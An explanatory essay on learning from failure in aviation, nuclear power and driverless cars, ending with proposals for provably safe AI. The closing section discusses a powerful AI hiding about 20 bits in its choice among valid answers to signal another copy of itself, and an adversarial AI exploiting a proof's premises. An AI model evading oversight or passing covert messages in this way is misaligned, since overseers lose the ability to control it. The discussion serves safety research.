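The response was much faster when a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down on its way from Cancún to Newark on October 30, 2025. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, says the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened during a switch between two of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the aircraft's pitch and roll, according to the agency. The US preliminary report, summarized in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, says the aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air and 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries.

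On November 28, EASA (2025) issued an emergency directive for the A319, A320 and A321, effective at midnight the next day. Airlines had to replace version L104 of the computer with version L103+. *EASA Emergency Airworthiness Directive A320* (2025) reproduces the directive's reasoning, which cites Airbus's preliminary finding that a malfunction of this computer was a *possible* contributing factor. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure.

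Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025). For most of the aircraft, the fix was essentially to undo a recent software update, which took a few hours at most (ch-aviation, *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, 2025). Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), published on January 5, requires the same kind of correction in the United States and bans airlines from installing the affected computers on certain aircraft. The European regulator, EASA, consulted on a draft and then replaced its emergency order with *Flight Controls* (2026), which took effect on July 22.

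The cause is still in dispute. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports on a lawsuit that alleges JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault when these computers switched over. The passengers' lawyers point out that the French notice does not mention solar radiation. A switchover and corrupted data could both have played a part.

Regulators issued a worldwide order 29 days after a minor accident, without waiting to be certain. They could act this quickly partly because the aircraft had landed safely with its data intact, and partly because airlines had an earlier version of the software that had been in service for years. But the software update had passed the normal approval process, and it put the same suspected fault into thousands of aircraft. Engineers can learn more from one failure when aircraft are alike, but a single mistake can then endanger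 the whole fleet.

### How well the explanation holds up

If design stability matters as much as Downer thinks, new types should have worse early records than familiar ones. Some have, including the A320, the first airliner with fully digital fly-by-wire controls. It had three fatal crashes in its first four years, at least two of which involved problems with how pilots used its new automatic modes. But other new types have had good early records. Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, flew for 18 years before a passenger died in a crash. The 787, whose structure is largely carbon composite, flew for more than 13 years before its first fatal crash, Air India 171, and investigators have not established whether the aircraft's design was to blame.

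An accident-free early record is only limited evidence that an aircraft is safe. Boeing's 747-8 has had no accident that destroyed the aircraft, but it has made fewer than a million flights. By the usual statistical rule, that is too few to rule out a rate of three such accidents per million flights, nearly three times the average for all jets since 1959.

The 737 is a good test of Downer's account because Boeing has revised it repeatedly since the 1960s. The first versions have lost 1.76 aircraft per million departures, the second group 0.88 and the third 0.16. The MAX has lost 0.27, from two crashes in its first two years of service. This pattern fits his account, since the MAX crashes came from a new function that Boeing presented as a small change. But two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and the earlier versions also flew when navigation, weather forecasts and training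 were worse.

Those other improvements account for much of the gain in safety. Jet engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced. Airbus divides jets into four generations and reports that accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground were 87 percent less frequent in the third than in the second. It credits better navigation displays and systems that warn of terrain ahead. From the third generation to the fourth, accidents caused by loss of control fell by 91 percent, which Airbus attributes to fly-by-wire controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits.

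Airbus aircraft made most of the fourth-generation flights, so the company has an interest in this comparison. Newer aircraft may also fly for richer airlines or on easier routes. The fourth generation's recent rate of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights is based on fewer than ten accidents in a decade, so including Air India 171 would raise it noticeably. Still, the large fall in loss-of-control accidents is hard to explain if radical innovation always makes aircraft less safe.

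Terrain warnings fit Downer's theory better, because the industry was changing its designs in response to failures. The FAA made the warnings compulsory after the TWA crash and later improved the requirement. Fly-by-wire was not introduced in response to a particular accident, and there were accidents in its early years, but it seems to have made flying safer once pilots and engineers learned how to use it. Design stability is best understood as a limit on how much a manufacturer changes at once.

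Aircraft design also explains only part of the difference in safety between airlines. In 2021–2025, African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents, fatal and nonfatal, per million flights, while North Asian airlines had 0.14. The aircraft come from the same few manufacturers, though their ages and the mix of types differ. Maintenance, crew training, airports and regulation probably account for much of this nearly fortyfold gap. Downer's argument concerns the reliability of the aircraft, which is only one reason flights are safe.

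Certification helped create the stability that Downer admires. A manufacturer can have a new version approved as an amendment to an older aircraft's certificate, and the parts it leaves unchanged often need to meet only the older rules. This can save years of work, so familiar designs are also cheaper, and manufacturers are tempted to describe a large change as a small one. Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny of new designs but can't define exactly what makes a modification "light". He concludes that the process depends on managers willing to pay for caution that no rule requires.

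Downer sees signs that Boeing has become less willing. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. Everyone knew that the bolts were necessary, so this was not a rational accident. He admits that one case is a small sample but argues that a company that misses bolts is unlikely to be making the harder decisions well.

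### Why reactors differ

The world has more than 400 nuclear power reactors, which have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total. That is about 175 million hours, which the jet fleet flies in a little over two years. Reactors also vary more in design than airliners do. American utilities ordered customized plants from several suppliers, Britain built its gas-cooled reactors to several designs, and the Soviet Union built types that no other country used.

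Five large power reactors have suffered serious core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 7,000 if we count Fukushima as a single event. A common benchmark in the United States is no more than one per 10,000. The accidents are too few and the designs too varied for us to tell whether a particular modern reactor meets it.

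The Fukushima accident involved the same mistake of treating backups as independent. The operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but they still needed cooling, and the tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators at once. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and the Japanese government has estimated the cost at more than 20 trillion yen. By May 2012, every reactor in Japan had stopped, so the country was no longer gaining operating experience, whereas airlines could keep flying other aircraft while investigators studied the Comet.

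The nuclear industry does learn from smaller failures. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators recognized the problem in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted because the operators didn't realize what had happened. Nobody had clearly warned them about the earlier incident, much as nobody had warned TWA's pilots about the mountain. American utilities then founded an institute to share reports of such incidents, and operators worldwide set up a similar body after Chernobyl.

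France came closest to aviation's approach by building dozens of reactors in a few standard series. When inspectors found cracks in safety pipework at one plant in late 2021, engineers knew which others to check, and about a dozen reactors were out of service for checks and repairs in 2022. As with the A320, the standard design made the problem easier to trace but also stopped many machines at once.

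### Demands on reactor software

Reactors' service record is too limited for operators to check the reliability they claim for protection systems. Littlewood and Strigini report that Sizewell B's protection system was required to fail on no more than one in ten million demands. This limit presumably covers the software and its simpler backup together, since the plan originally allowed the software alone to fail on one demand in 10,000. Twenty years later, the limit for the proposed British version of the European Pressurized Reactor (EPR) was one in a billion, 100 times as strict. Littlewood and Strigini were discouraged that requirements had become so much stricter while the ability to check them had not kept up.

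If 400 reactors each needed such a system twice a year, they would take nearly 4 million years to produce the 3 billion successful demands that would support this figure. The figure could come only from analysis, including an assumption about how often separate systems fail together. British regulators objected to the design's heavy reliance on computers, and the designers added a backup system that used no computers.

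Reactor protection software can be much simpler than flight control software. Littlewood and Strigini note that in principle it could be a few lines of code with no operating system, which makes it a much better candidate for proof and exhaustive review. Simple software does not prevent a generator from flooding, but it could reduce how much a reactor's designers need to learn from software failures.

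### When learning from failure works

Suppose a hidden fault causes trouble at a rate $\lambda$ per flight, a fleet makes $N$ flights a year, and the design stays the same for $T$ years. The expected number of times that engineers will see the fault is

$$n = \lambda N T.$$

A fault that appears once in 10 million flights will show up about once a year in a fleet that makes 10 million flights a year. Concorde had less than a 1 percent chance of revealing it in its whole career. A fault that appears once in 10,000 reactor-years would take about 200 years on average to show up, even with 50 identical reactors running. Learning from such rare faults therefore requires many similar units, and Downer doubts that aviation's methods will transfer to technologies that lack them.

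*Losses must be bounded* so that people can survive a failure and will accept the risk of a few more while engineers correct the design. The deaths in an airliner crash are usually limited to the people aboard and some on the ground, whereas a reactor accident can make a region uninhabitable for years. Engineers can learn from near misses instead of accidents, but only for dangers that usually give some warning before they cause a disaster.

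Engineers also need *visible failures* whose causes they can find. Flight recorders, recovered wreckage, and pilots who can report mistakes without losing their licenses all help. A backup that fails silently is not counted in $n$ until someone tests it or needs it.

Finally, the *design must change slowly*. If engineers replace it every year, $T$ resets to zero each time for every part whose behavior the change could affect. Lessons from the old design apply only to the extent that the new one resembles it, and someone has to judge how similar they are.

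## Driverless cars on public roads

Driverless taxis meet most of these conditions for learning from failure. Thousands of nearly identical cars record what their sensors detect, and a crash rarely harms more than a few people. They meet the condition of slow change least well, because companies update the software often. The cars also use neural networks to recognize what is around them, so their record is the largest body of evidence on how an autonomous system with learned components behaves among the public.

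Most of that evidence concerns one company, Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo (2026), they now cover more than 4 million miles a week, so the total by late November should be about 350 million.

### The 275-million-mile test

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies the formula for failure-free testing to deaths on American roads. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95 percent confidence, the distance is

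$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles without a death.}$$

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20 percent safer than people, confirming the difference would take more than 10 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

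Waymo has driven more than 275 million miles, but most of them were with the public as passengers, so the conclusion about testing before release still holds. Waymo also hasn't passed the test, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

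The Waymo car did not start any of these crashes. But the human figure includes every death, whoever was to blame, so we have to include these three in the test, which raises the required distance to about 710 million miles. We could leave out deaths that someone else caused, but we would then have to leave them out of the human figure too, which would make it lower and harder to beat.

### Waymo's own figures

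Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare them sooner. Waymo takes its crash data from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, requires from every company running automated cars. It compares this data with police records and traffic estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and leaves out freeways. The table gives its results up to June 2026.

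| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals reflect chance variation in the number of crashes behind each rate, but not possible error in the human benchmark. The last row depends on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it can't get the police report in time, so late reports could raise the count. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 90 percent.

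The improvement varies a lot by crash type. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over this distance, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes the figures were 169 and 88, so rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo's employees developed these methods and published them in peer-reviewed journals. The company has an interest in the results, but it releases the data so that others can repeat the calculations. It also worked with the insurer Swiss Re to study claims, which don't depend on anyone calling the police, over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models.

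### An independent count

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint released in July, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. The federal reports included incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, which no human driver would report, so the researchers read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that 22 percent of 736 crashes might have led to such a call, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

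Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, with an interval of 68 to 89 percent. The results for less common crashes are much less certain. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected, but the interval runs from 62 percent fewer to nearly four times as many.

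The three researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, though two of them had to agree on each case. The mileage also came from Waymo, because the law does not require companies to publish it and most don't. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate crash rates for the other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, so it can cover every company that files reports, but a company could have a reassuring mix and still crash far too often.

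### How much depends on the benchmark

The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco, where Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo raises its figure to include crashes not reported to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's benchmark would still be about 4.6.

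The rest of the difference probably comes mainly from the choice of roads. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and busy city centers have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it relies on a model of how risk varies across the city. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while the reduction based on Teoh and colleagues' figures is 76 percent. The cars do better than human drivers on both benchmarks, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

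Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to about 74 percent. The correction is a national average, and reporting rates may differ between cities. The other two rows of the table are not corrected, so they may understate Waymo's advantage.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Nearly half of the 64 crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. But 41 percent happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers. Nobody has mileage broken down by speed limit and time of day, so we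 can't tell the net effect of these differences.

There isn't yet enough data to compare deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars with deaths in crashes involving human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo had driven by June. The difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo's cars had been in no more than one, and they had already been in two, in San Francisco and Tempe. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.

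### Updates change the car

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's comment that the RAND calculation works by "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's total mileage covers many software releases, several generations of equipment and a growing list of cities, so neither the system nor its use has stayed the same. The company pools the miles because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each part for a useful comparison.

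The pooled average describes the fleet's record so far and is much weaker evidence about a recent release. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) describes a fault that affected releases from August 20, 2025, until an update on November 5. At the 2 million miles a week Waymo was then driving, those releases covered about 22 million miles. If they had also doubled the rate of injury crashes, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 percent to about 81.

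The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more cars on the road, but that its crash rate per mile is falling. The falling rate is somewhat reassuring, but Waymo has to decide whether each new release is safe before using it to carry the public without a human driver, so the decision depends on simulation, supervised testing and argument.

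### What the averages miss

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but also hit her, and stopped with her underneath. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull out of traffic, so it drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her.

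Cruise's first reports to federal regulators left out that its car had dragged a person. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, Cruise stopped its driverless service, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Crash statistics count this as one serious crash that another driver started. Comparing crash rates would therefore not show that the car pulled over with a person underneath it, which hardly any human driver would have done.

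Waymo's school bus fault didn't appear in injury statistics. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and Waymo's cars were also designed not to obstruct buses. Both rules are sensible, but the software ranked them wrongly. It sometimes treated a car waiting behind a stopped school bus as being in the way, and the car then drove past. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 cases, one of them while a student was still in the road.

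Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and recalled more than 3,000 cars in December. But NHTSA opened an inquiry on November 9, 2026, into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations happened after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements since then and has received no citations since March.

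Water and roadworks have caused similar trouble. In April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the resulting recall covered 3,791 cars and that regulators estimated all of them had the defect. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) counts at least 13 cases. Waymo had stopped using freeways in May and resumed after making changes.

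Despite the changes, three Waymo taxis entered the same closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco, and on November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the department as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too.

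On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on November 6.

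These recalls serve the same purpose as near-miss reports in aviation, since nobody was hurt in the school bus, flood or construction zone incidents. But as with the A320, the same software fault can be in every vehicle in the fleet.

### A child near a school

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. HotNews.ro's *Waymo, divizia de mașini autonome a Google, anchetată în urma unui accident*, citing Reuters, reports that in Waymo's simulation, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

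That comparison starts when the child comes into view, with the simulated driver in the same situation as the car. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026) says NHTSA is also looking at the seconds before, to find out whether the car was cautious enough for a road near a school. A careful parent driving past the school at drop-off time might have been going 10 miles per hour. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 3.5 meters to stop from that speed, but about 7.4 meters from 17 miles per hour. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board both opened investigations, and neither had announced findings by late November.

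### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers could instead define careful driving as a set of rules and prove that a car following them never causes a crash. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed this in 2017 and called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rules cover keeping a safe distance, cutting in, giving way, and driving where something may be hidden.

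The rule for following another car is the simplest. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind needs a response time $\rho$ before it brakes, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that time. With $v_r$ and $v_f$ as the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

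Here $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate, $b_{\min}$ is the least braking it is guaranteed to apply, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking we expect from the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

Take two cars traveling at 20 m/s, about 45 miles per hour. Let the response time be half a second, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's 8 m/s². Then

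$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 40 \text{ meters},$$

which happens to match the two-second gap that driving instructors teach.

The answer is only as accurate as the numbers put into it. If the rear car is on an icy patch and can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs a gap of about 96 meters. If the front car hits a stationary truck and stops almost instantly, the rear car needs about 65 meters, because the front car has slowed faster than the assumed maximum of 8 m/s². Assuming the worst in every case would leave gaps so large that other drivers would keep cutting in, so someone has to decide which assumptions are reasonable. A 2022 standard from the engineering body IEEE lists the assumptions that developers of such models must make, but it does not set the values.

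A car that always follows these rules can still be in a crash, for example if it stops at a red light and a driver looking at a phone hits it from behind. The proof covers only crashes that the car would cause, not how often others will hit it. Waymo's record reflects this difference, whatever rules its software uses. Teoh and colleagues' study found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40 percent less often, though the interval for that figure just includes no difference.

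Being blameless is also a weak standard for protecting people. A car that brakes sharply for a plastic bag may be legally in the right when the truck behind hits it, but its passengers would have been safer if it hadn't braked. The distance rule would not have helped the woman under the Cruise taxi, because it doesn't cover what a car should do after a collision. Like a runtime monitor, a program that enforces these rules can't protect anyone the sensors miss.

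### A safety case for a driverless car

Proof, testing and road data each cover something the others leave out. UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organization Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out how to combine them. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and the people who support it, and to have independent assessors examine the case. It also gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the case must address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard doesn't set a required crash rate or a list of tests to pass.

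UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking the argument once the cars are on the road. They attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in the case. If a measurement goes outside its limit, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. Part of a simplified case for a driverless taxi might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence before release | Warning sign on the road |
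|---|---|---|
| The car can stop if the vehicle ahead brakes | Proof of the distance rule, brake tests | Gaps below the minimum |
| It recognizes closed lanes | Tests on recorded and staged roadworks | Any entry into a closed lane |
| It does not move with a person underneath | Design review, simulated collisions, tests with dummies | Any movement after contact with a person |
| It injures people less often than human drivers do | Simulation, supervised driving | Injury crashes per million miles |

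The proof supports only the first row, and it still needs the brake tests to justify its value for $b_{\min}$. A crash rate supports only the last row. Waymo's 13 construction zone incidents would have contradicted the claim in the second row without affecting the one in the fourth, and other evidence could contradict the fourth without affecting the second. If Cruise's engineers had written out the third row, they would have had to ask how the car would know that someone was underneath it.

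The safety standard UL 4600 is voluntary in the United States. Waymo says it uses its own safety case to decide whether a release is ready, then uses its published crash rates to check that process. That order seems right, but outsiders can examine the crash data much more easily than the safety case. The people who write a safety case, like those who wrote the Nimrod's, also usually want the product approved.

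### Is "better than human drivers" a good target?

Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure of any one system about once in a billion flight hours, regardless of how well human pilots perform. The target for driverless cars is usually set relative to human drivers. The American road death rate that Kalra and Paddock used works out to one death in about 3 million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour. A driverless car that matched that rate would be as safe as the average driver, but the same rate would be very poor for an airliner.

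There is a good case for the lower target, because human drivers will keep killing people while engineers perfect driverless cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that putting the cars on the road early could help them improve faster and save more lives overall, though a bad crash could also turn the public against them and stop the industry. Aviation's target also could not be demonstrated in advance. That would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or 90 billion miles, which Waymo would need more than 400 years to drive at its present pace.

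"Better than human drivers" is a vague standard, because the average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted people. A sober commuter who switches to a car slightly safer than the average driver may be less safe. Waymo uses a computer model of an attentive driver in simulations, but it can't calculate a crash rate for real attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while fully attentive.

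The target also becomes less adequate as the fleet grows. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If cars 20 percent safer than human drivers did all of that driving, about 28,000 people would still die in crashes each year. That driving takes about 107 billion hours, so even at aviation's figure of one fatal crash per billion hours, a fault would cause about 107 fatal crashes a year.

It is reasonable to let a few thousand driverless cars carry passengers while engineers learn from the results, provided the cars are much safer than the human average. Waymo appears to meet that condition on injuries. But a good average shouldn't excuse a particular danger that an ordinary driver would easily avoid. Aviation regulators assess each hazard separately, and California did the same in November when it took Waymo off the freeways over incidents in which nobody had been hurt.

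## General-purpose AI and the claim that only proof will do

A driverless taxi has one job, and a regulator can ban it from the freeway if it drives badly. A general-purpose AI model can debug a bank's software for one customer and plan a chemistry experiment for another. Companies also run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Some researchers think such systems will become too capable for the gradual methods that made airliners safe, and that only mathematical proof can replace those methods.

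Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest version of this claim. They argue that proof is the only path to controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as people can. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, develop a more detailed and more cautious version, with Tegmark and Omohundro among the 17 authors. The argument they share has three premises:

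1. Some failures of advanced AI would be so bad that people could not survive them and learn from them.
2. Tests cannot cover everything a capable system may do, especially if someone is trying to make it fail.
3. Engineers can obtain proofs of safety if they have a mathematical description of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a way to check one against the other.

They conclude that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to supply such a guarantee before they deploy it.

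### World model, specification and verifier

The proposed guarantee has the same form as the theorems about trains and aircraft. Its *world model* is an environment model that describes how the AI's outputs affect people and things. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, including how much risk society will tolerate. The *verifier* produces evidence, such as a proof, that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes.

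Suppose a laboratory uses a powerful AI to design DNA and a machine to make it. A small program called a *gatekeeper* sits between them and passes on a design only if the AI supplies a valid proof that the design meets the specification. The proof checker can be very simple. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for ordinary mathematics that is only 300 lines long. Nobody has to understand the AI itself, because however clever or hostile it is, it can't produce a valid proof of a false theorem.

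A general-purpose AI might still do harm with a valid answer. If a million different factory schedules all meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry about 20 bits of hidden information, perhaps to another copy of itself. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer.

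Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the same kind of check into hardware. Processors would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance. DNA machines, drones and chip factories would require proofs too, so a terrorist with a plan for an engineered virus would have to get past several checks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the programs running on this hardware to be conventional code. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would translate those methods into code that a computer can verify.

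Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of the guarantee by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: a proven simplification of the laws of physics |
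| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges assess the system | 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search for failures that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a figure that the true probability of failure cannot exceed |

Under one proposed scale, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, engineers can stop the verifier's search at any time and know how much it has left uncovered. A proof that failure is impossible in the model reaches level 9, and so does a proof that the probability of failure is at most 20 percent. The levels rank kinds of evidence, so a high level does not by itself mean a low risk.

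Many of these guarantees are therefore probabilistic, and doubts about the world model weaken them further. Suppose engineers prove that a system is safe in the model for $n$ steps, and the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the system will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

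If the system acts once a second and $\epsilon$ is one in a million, this comes to 92 percent for a day but only 7 percent for a 30-day month. The true figures may be much higher, because a mistake in the model need not cause harm. Ammann points out that engineers can verify a system for a short period and require a new verification before it continues. This helps if they can find and correct the model's mistakes between verifications.

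### Why only a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that only proof will do on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms. They reason that because computers have a finite number of states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof. They argue that a powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will exploit it.

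The argument is right about a finite mathematical model, where a property either holds in every reachable state or fails in at least one. A safe design in such a model has a proof, but the proof might be far too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof is not necessarily unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without anyone having checked a proof, but they reply that people would then have to rely on other evidence, which a clever adversary could manipulate.

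That reply is serious because most of aviation's evidence comes from things that aren't trying to deceive anyone, such as metal, which cracks at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching.

But an adversary can also attack the premises of a proof. Ice breaks a proof's assumption about a car's braking by chance, at a rate that engineers can measure, but an intelligent attacker will look for the easiest assumption to break. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, and so meets that specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have already hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

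Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the hardware, with sensors that detect tampering and erase a device's secret keys. Ideally, they would also like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack, but they list this as a problem for future research. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that this kind of proof could last, because it might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

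Both papers also appeal to industries that became safe by means other than proof. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their automatic checks to drug regulation, in which companies must prove to government experts that a drug meets safety standards. But companies do that with clinical trials, not mathematical proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence that theory makes bridges safer, but designers use theory to estimate loads and then add a margin for what they may have missed.

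### Modeling cells and people

The main dispute is whether anyone can build good enough models. Andrew Dickson, a critic of both papers, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for biology or society. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal tools to check its software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

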